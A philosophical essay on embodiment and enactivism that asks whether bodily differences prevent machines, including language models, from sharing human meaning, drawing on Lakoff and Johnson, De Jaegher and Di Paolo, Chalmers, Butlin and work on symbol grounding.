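All these models are at least a year old, and this ability can change quickly. Gemini 2.0 mistook a still display of dots in the shape of a person for a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but it failed when the display was turned by 20 degrees. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues expect further training and better designs to overcome such failures. If models without bodies come to recognize the figure in the dots as well as people do, it will be hard to argue that the task requires experience of moving.

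### The inside of the body

Kadambi and colleagues distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the surroundings, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring and regulating one's own internal state. They think a model with only external embodiment would still be missing something. Robots and simulated agents are giving models some external embodiment. But Kadambi and colleagues write that, as of October 2025, nobody had applied internal embodiment, in the biological sense, to models that combine language with images.

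Kadambi and colleagues give the example of a dinner guest who hears "Where is the salt?" The guest understands this as a request, and is aware of where their own body is, how to grip a salt shaker and what the speaker wants. A current model can usually work out that the question is a request too. But Kadambi and colleagues argue that it has no bodily experience of what the words describe, so it can interpret "hunger" without ever having needed food.

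They also argue that signals from inside the body differ from inputs like sound or pictures. An organism has to keep its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits or die, so these signals matter to it in a way that a photograph need not. This is close to the enactivist idea of sense-making.

Kadambi and colleagues propose giving models internal variables, such as energy and temperature, that rise and fall over time, then testing whether an agent stops to rest or find "food" even when this delays its assigned task. They hope that such agents would understand people's needs better and behave less indifferently towards them. An enactivist who requires autonomy would probably not be satisfied, because nothing happens to the model itself when a simulated energy level reaches zero unless a programmer has arranged it. Kadambi and colleagues have described what current models lack,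 but a simulated version would supply it only if regulating a number is enough like regulating a body.

### What agreement with people measures

Nearly all these tests measure how well a model's answers agree with people's. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, showed that this agreement can improve a great deal without giving the model a body. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further on people's ratings of how strongly 2,358 English words relate to the senses and parts of the body. They compared distances between words, as Xu and colleagues had done, on an evaluation set of 1,572 words. The correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

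Training on Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, also raised the English figure to 0.58. It even improved the ratings for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. So the model probably already had some of the relevant knowledge and needed to learn how to express it as a rating. Training on questions and answers instead helped very little, which suggests that much of what the model learned was how to do the rating task. Either way, the training gave it no new way to see, touch or move.

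A high score therefore shows that a model can predict how people judge things. This is useful to know, but it is not evidence that the model has experiences, and a low score is equally poor evidence that it has none. A dog that could answer questions might be bad at estimating how much people experience a flower by smelling it, but that would not show that the dog could not smell the flower. The gap that Xu and colleagues measured is a difference in how well the models predict what people with bodies would say, and it should not count as the difference between having a body and having none.

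This knowledge depends on the bodies of the people who wrote the models' training text. Marjieh and colleagues compare learning about perception from text to exploring a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive. If those inhabitants had seen colour in four dimensions, as goldfish seem to, a model trained on the archive might well learn a four-dimensional colour space without any change to its hardware. The colour circle that GPT-4 reproduced depends indirectly on human cones. The small-changes claim is about a more direct dependence, that of an agent's experience on its own body, and none of these tests measures a language model's experience, if it has any.

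## Whether different bodies prevent shared meaning

Language models can agree closely with people about how words relate to the senses, and robots with different grippers can follow the same instruction. Someone who accepts the small-changes claim could grant all this and still deny that a machine ever means what a person means. The argument would run as follows:

1. What an agent means by its words depends on its experience.
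2. An agent's experience depends on its body, and even a small difference in body makes a difference to the experience.
3. A machine's body differs from every human body, if it has a body at all.
4. So a machine's experience, if it has any, differs from every human's.
5. So a machine cannot mean what humans mean.

Step 3 is obviously true. The evidence for step 2 is mixed. A difference of one amino acid in a cone pigment changes which lights look alike, but the brain can probably compensate for most of the effect of a small difference in eye spacing. Even if every small difference in body changed experience, step 5 would require a much stronger premise than step 1, namely that even the slightest difference in experience changes meaning.

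Step 4 also leaves open the possibility that a machine has no experience at all. That might be a good reason to deny that the machine means anything, but it wouldn't depend on the details of human eyes and limbs, because it would apply equally to a machine that had a perfect copy of a human body and no experience.

### Spheres without a front or a back

Shapiro's conceptualization thesis offers a way around these gaps by linking the body directly to concepts. Its best-known defenders are the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. In Edge's *A Conversation with George Lakoff* (1999), Lakoff said that "we cannot think just anything" because the nature of our bodies structures the concepts we think with.

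According to *Embodied cognition*, Lakoff and Johnson's argument starts from metaphor. People often come to understand an unfamiliar thing through a familiar one. A child who knows what a foot race is can learn what an election is by thinking of the candidates as runners, who may start too fast or try to trip one another. But not every concept can come from an earlier one, so people must learn some basic concepts directly. Lakoff and Johnson think these come from moving a human body around. People have the concept "up" because they stand erect, and almost every movement they make changes or maintains their upright position. "Front", "back", "pushing" and "pulling" have similar origins. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *Embodied Mind, Embodied Meaning, Embodied Thought*, Johnson adds that we project directions such as up and down, or front and back, from our own bodies onto space, objects and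 other people. If abstract concepts grow out of basic ones, and basic ones reflect the kind of body that formed them, then all our concepts reflect the kind of body we have.

Lakoff and Johnson imagine beings that are uniform spheres, floating in place and perceiving equally well in every direction. They say such beings would have no concepts of front and back.

*Embodied cognition* objects that this is pure speculation, since nobody has a spherical being to test. It seems plausible that the spheres would never come up with "front" by themselves. But a human visitor could tell them that a person's front is the side with the face, and that a cart's front is the side that usually goes first. The spheres could then pick out the fronts of people and carts quite reliably, much as people born blind learn from conversation that staring lasts longer than glancing. So the example suggests that a body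 limits which concepts its owner would invent, a weaker claim than the conceptualization thesis. The example also concerns a body very different from ours, whereas a person with short legs or close-set eyes has a front and a back like everyone else.

The inference from different metaphors to different meanings is also doubtful, because how someone learned a concept need not be part of the concept. One child may learn about elections by thinking of races and another by voting for a class captain, but both can still agree about who won an election.

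Lakoff and Johnson have a better case with colour. In *The Embodied Mind*, a chapter of their 1999 book that shares its title with the book by Varela, Thompson and Rosch, they point out that some reds are central to the category "red", while purplish and orangish reds lie at its edges. They trace this structure to the cones and the brain, since nothing in the light or in the surfaces corresponds to it, and conclude that the meaning of "red" cannot simply be a relation between the word and something in the world. They are surely right that nobody could explain why we group these shades together without mentioning human cones. But explaining why people have a concept is different from saying what it means. We probably count in tens because we have ten fingers, yet "ten" does not mean anything about fingers, and a person with eight fingers can use it correctly.

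### Concepts and conceptions

Some psychologists think the body shapes what concepts mean as well as how they originate. Lawrence Barsalou proposes that thinking of a lake reactivates the parts of the brain that were active when the thinker saw, heard or swam in lakes. On this view, "lake" means something like "a thing that looks like this, sounds like this and lets me swim in it", and a creature with different senses and limbs would mean something else by the word.

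*Embodied cognition* describes two experiments that seem to support this. Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis asked people to press a button to say whether a pan was upside down. They answered faster with the right hand when the handle pointed right, although its direction didn't matter to the task. Pierce Edmiston and Gary Lupyan found that visual interference made people worse at answering questions about how things look, such as whether a swan has a beak, but not at questions such as whether a swan lays eggs.

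Critics reply by distinguishing a concept from a conception. The concept "bachelor" means an unmarried man. One person's conception of a bachelor may include being young and going to a lot of parties, while another may think of a widowed uncle. Both mean the same thing by the word, because these pictures are not part of its meaning. Likewise, knowing how to grasp a pan may be part of a person's conception of pans, and a picture of a beak may be part of their conception of swans. Someone who had never held a pan could still have the concept of a pan.

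The distinction is clear for "bachelor", which has a definition. It is harder to apply to "lake" or "pain", because people don't agree on what belongs to the concept and what is merely associated with it. An enactivist might therefore reject the distinction and say that a thing's meaning for an agent is everything that matters to the agent about it. But we need something like the distinction to make sense of disagreement. If everything a person believed about elephants were part of what they meant by the word, the blind people who think that elephants have fur would not be wrong about elephants. They would be talking about some other animal, and nobody could correct them.

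### Three ways to share a meaning

"Shared meaning" can mean that two speakers have the same experience when they use a word. It can also mean that they have the same concept, so their words pick out the same things and they can agree or disagree about them. Or it can mean only that they coordinate well enough to understand each other for the purpose at hand.

Shared experience, shared concepts and successful coordination do not always occur together. Blind and sighted people seem to share the concept of a sparkle without sharing the experience of seeing one. Two of Steels and Belpaeme's agents could coordinate without a common concept, even if one used a word for bright things and the other used it for yellow things.

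Of these three, the argument from small changes threatens only shared experience. If every difference in body changes experience, no machine has exactly the experiences that a human has. It follows that a machine lacks human concepts only if having a concept consists in having certain experiences. That is plausible for a few words, such as "red", "dizzy" and "painful", at least when a speaker uses them to describe how something looks or feels, but not for "election" or "prime number". Agents with different sensors can also develop a working vocabulary, so a difference in experience doesn't prevent coordination. Step 5 is therefore true if "mean what humans mean" requires an identical experience, and otherwise unsupported for most words.

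### The same argument about a neighbour

The argument has a more general problem. If your neighbour's eyes are 3 mm closer together than yours, steps 3 to 5 work just as well with "your neighbour" in place of "a machine", and they then imply that your neighbour cannot mean what you mean. They also imply that you cannot mean what you meant last year if you have lost weight or changed your glasses.

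If this conclusion is right, no two people ever share a meaning, but if people do share meanings, a difference in body is not enough to prevent it. Either way, the argument gives no reason to single out machines. Lakoff and Johnson face a similar problem when they define an embodied concept as a neural structure that belongs to, or makes use of, the brain's systems for sensing and moving. No two brains have exactly the same structures, so people can share concepts only if similar structures are enough, and then we need to know how similar they must be.

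An enactivist could answer that large bodily differences prevent shared meaning and small ones don't. This is sensible, but it gives up the small-changes claim at the step where the argument relied on it. It also fits poorly with how much blind and sighted people agree, despite the large difference between their bodies.

A better answer appeals to what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared activities against which words make sense. People eat, sleep, tire, carry things, look after children and die, and having eyes a few millimetres closer together or further apart changes none of this. The 1991 definition of "embodied" already placed the body in a wider cultural context. In *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, Wallis (2026) similarly argues that different cultures divide up the world in roughly the same ways because human activities are much the same everywhere. He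 uses Wittgenstein's example of a community of builders, in which a child learns to fetch a slab when someone calls "slab!". The child can take part, and even learn to predict what the builder will want next, before it understands that words stand for things.

This answer explains why your neighbour's eyes don't matter, and why people born blind can mean what others mean, since they take part in nearly all the same activities. But it makes a body important only insofar as it lets an agent join in or keeps it out. A machine can join in some human activities and not others, so one would expect its grasp of words to vary with the subject. A model that prepares a company's accounts takes part in the practice of sending invoices, but no model takes part in eating. Wallis suggests that language models have recommended putting glue on pizza because they have never tasted glue. This is not very convincing,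 because most people have never tasted wallpaper paste, yet they would not put it on pizza. They know what paste is for, which a model can learn from text.

### Meaning made in conversation

Another enactivist answer is that two agents can make meaning together, so they do not need matching experiences before they meet. The best-known account of how they do this is *Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007), which starts from the way people coordinate their movements, often without trying. For example, an adult and a small child naturally walk at different speeds, but they stay roughly together on a walk because the adult slows down now and then and the child skips a step or two.

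De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue that people also coordinate their sense-making. In what they call participatory sense-making, people's interaction changes how each of them makes sense of things and can produce meanings that neither would have reached alone. In a video call with a slight delay, for example, one speaker praised a presentation as "pretty good" and got no immediate response. She took the pause for disagreement and added, "If you're into that kind of work." The other person, who may have liked the presentation just as much, replied that someone has to do it. They may have ended up with a cooler opinion than either started with.

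If they are right, different bodies do not in themselves prevent shared meaning, as the adult and child show. There are limits, since a sponge that is soft to a person is solid ground to an ant, and it is hard to see how the two could share an understanding of it. But creatures that can interact can make up for many bodily differences by adjusting to each other.

However, De Jaegher and Di Paolo exclude present-day machines for another reason. They define a social interaction as one that two or more autonomous agents regulate together, so that it sustains itself without destroying the autonomy of any of them. Their example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. Neither wants the encounter to go on, but each sidestep prompts another. If one party loses its autonomy, the other is no longer interacting socially and is dealing only with "a tool, an object,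 or a problem". By this standard, a person who talks to a language model is making sense of things alone.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies the idea to language models more generously. It treats writing a prompt as a participatory act in which person and model influence each other. It says that the model has no intentions of its own and no biological autonomy, and that any opinion it appears to hold belongs to the exchange and not to an inner subject. This departs from De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition, though an experiment they cite gives some reason for it. Babies interacted happily with their mothers over a two-way television link, but became upset when the experimenters replaced the live picture with a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. They were upset because the recording did not respond to what they were doing. A language model does respond, so in this respect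 it is closer to the live mother than to the recording.

But something can influence a conversation without taking part in it. The pause that changed the speaker's opinion of the presentation came from the video link, which wasn't making sense of anything. A person and a model can share meaning in the sense of coordinating, for example by settling what counts as a short summary. De Jaegher and Di Paolo also require that the outcome matter to someone on each side.

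### Autonomy and not shape

Autopoietic enactivists generally see machines' lack of autonomy as the obstacle to shared meaning, and think the shape of the body has little to do with it. They count a bacterium as autonomous, but not a robot with perfect copies of human limbs. In *The enactive approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson describe research on how bacteria move towards food. Some species do not move towards a chemical that resembles food but that they cannot digest, even though it excites their sensors. What the chemical means to the bacterium therefore seems to depend on what it does for the cell, as well as on what the cell can detect.

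Di Paolo and Thompson also argue that a computer program cannot have this kind of stake in things. Each process in an autonomous system would stop without the others because nothing else would keep it going. They regard this lack of other support as something different from a job that a part does, so a functionalist, who defines a system by the jobs its parts do, will leave it out. They allow, however, that a body might not consist only of biochemical processes, so a machine whose parts actually kept one another going could count as autonomous.

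On this view, an agent needs autonomy to mean anything at all. The view does not depend on the claim that small changes in the body change experience, because squid and people both have something at stake despite their very different bodies. Nor is it strictly about sharing human meaning, since a squid makes sense of its world without sharing our concepts. Rafiee and Sutton make a related complaint that work on language models has largely neglected norms that come from the agent itself.

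Language models have nonetheless divided enactivists. Froese, who had earlier denied that any existing robot was autonomous, sets out a dilemma in the preprint *Sense-Making Reconsidered*. Enactivists long thought that a system could not use language competently without the perspective of a living being, but language models now use it competently. So either the models are sense-makers without being alive, or competent language use does not require sense-making. Froese chooses the first option and accepts language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body. He rejects the second partly because he thinks it would threaten Thompson's claim, made in a 2024 book with Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser, that human cognition is inseparable from lived experience.

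The problem seems smaller than he suggests. Human competence could depend on lived experience even if a machine reaches similar competence another way, especially if the machine learns from billions of sentences written by people with lived experience. *Large Models of What?* (2024), which approaches language from enactive cognitive science, compares language models to aircraft, which fly without doing what birds do. The comparison is helpful, but a critic could also use it to argue that language models really use language, just as aircraft really fly.

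### Concepts borrowed from a community

Philosophers outside enactivism have asked how much a mind could think without a body. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) examines the argument that language models cannot think because thought requires senses and they have none. He rejects the premise that thought requires senses. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, and says his case applies equally against the view that thought requires the capacity to move.

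Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything or form mental images. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Since we can conceive of such a being without contradiction, Chalmers takes it to be possible unless something about the nature of thinking rules it out. He considers the claim that all thinking consists partly in bodily processes, and the enactive claim that it consists partly in processes involving movement, but finds it much more plausible that only some thinking does.

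An autopoietic enactivist would say that Chalmers has assumed what he needs to prove, because we may only seem able to conceive of a thinker with nothing at stake. Chalmers allows that thinking might turn out to have a hidden essence that such a being lacks. In that case it would be doing something else, which he calls "schminking". But he thinks schminking would matter about as much as thinking does. This is a fair reply for arithmetic, since it is hard to say what such a being's proof about prime numbers would be missing.

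A being that also uses language could think about much more. After reading about Barack Obama, it could think about him, as most people do without ever meeting him. Chalmers also adapts Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid called "water" looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition. If two physically identical language users learned the word, one from people on Earth and the other from people on Twin Earth, they would refer to different liquids. So if Chalmers is right, a difference in meaning does not require a difference in body, and agents with very different bodies can refer to the same thing by belonging to the same linguistic community.

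He accepts that a being without senses could only partly grasp concepts such as "red", "loud" and "painful", and perhaps "walking", "dancing" and even space. It could still use these words knowledgeably, as a colour scientist who had seen only black and white things could talk about red.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin has worked out in more detail how a machine might acquire human concepts from a community. He relies on social externalism, the view that the meanings of a community's words partly determine what its members' thoughts are about. In an example from Tyler Burge, a person believes they have arthritis in the thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so the belief is false, but it is still about arthritis. The person shares doctors' concept of arthritis because they use the same word and would accept correction from people who know more.

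Butlin argues that a medical chatbot could share our concepts in the same way. It has never had a headache, so its conception of headaches is very different from a patient's. But if a user corrected it for calling a marker-pen stain a tattoo, it could change how it used the word, as a human learner would. He makes the same point about bodies, saying that an athlete born without legs can certainly understand a sentence about someone kicking a penalty.

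Butlin thought that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, represented only words. In his view, what a system represents depends on its function, and GPT-3's function was to continue a text. By contrast, the success of a chatbot that diagnoses rashes depends on the state of someone's skin, so the chatbot can have internal states about skin. This distinction is harder to draw now. After training current models to predict text, developers also train them to give correct answers and write working software, and whether software works does not depend on which word is likely to come next. By Butlin's test, such models look more like the chatbot than like GPT-3.

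An enactivist could still object that deferring to a community takes more than changing one's output after a correction. Burge's patient wants to be right about arthritis because their leg hurts. But wanting to be right does not seem necessary for referring to arthritis, since a bored student who copies the word into an essay also refers to the disease.

### Second-hand grounding

If a machine gets its concepts from a community, its connection to the things it talks about runs through other people. This raises the symbol grounding problem, which Harnad posed in 1990. If a machine relates its symbols only to other symbols, nothing seems to make them mean anything. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models circumvent this problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded.

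They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. On the human route, a person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person writes a prompt, the model produces some text, and the person interprets that. For a person in situation *h*, let *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed reader could draw from the texts, and *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

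*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

that is, if the answer contains nothing that the texts would not support. Anything extra is a hallucination. Suppose the texts say only that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model adds that it rained that day. On this definition the addition is a hallucination even if it did rain.

The framework clearly explains one way a model can go wrong, but it does not prove that models lack grounding. Floridi and colleagues include an arrow for a person's direct experience of the world but none for the model, so they assume the difference from the start. People and models also both learn from texts. What most people know about medieval kings or distant galaxies comes from other people's contact with the evidence, just as a model's knowledge does. Unlike models, people also have their own contact with cups, rain and other people, which helps them understand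 the rest.

Enactivists disagree about how much this matters. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text*, distinguishes the context of human life in which people use words from the co-text, the other words around them. He holds that language models process only co-text and do not understand meaning, but that they compensate remarkably well because the patterns in human writing are closely tied to how people make sense of things. Wallis goes further and denies that the models have a symbol grounding problem. In his account of the builders, the child's brain stores a sequence of tokens that stand for its own activities, such as carrying a slab, and predicts which comes next. He thinks language models do something similar with human practices. But the child has carried slabs itself, whereas a model's tokens come from text by people who did, so the comparison seems to support Floridi and colleagues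 at least as well as it supports Wallis.

A model with tools is a less clear case than one that only reads. When a model runs a program and gets an error message, or moves a robot's arm and receives camera images showing that the cup has fallen over, it gets information that nobody had written down. Floridi and colleagues' diagram would then need an arrow from the world to the machine. It is an open question how much information the machine would have to get this way before its grounding counted as its own.
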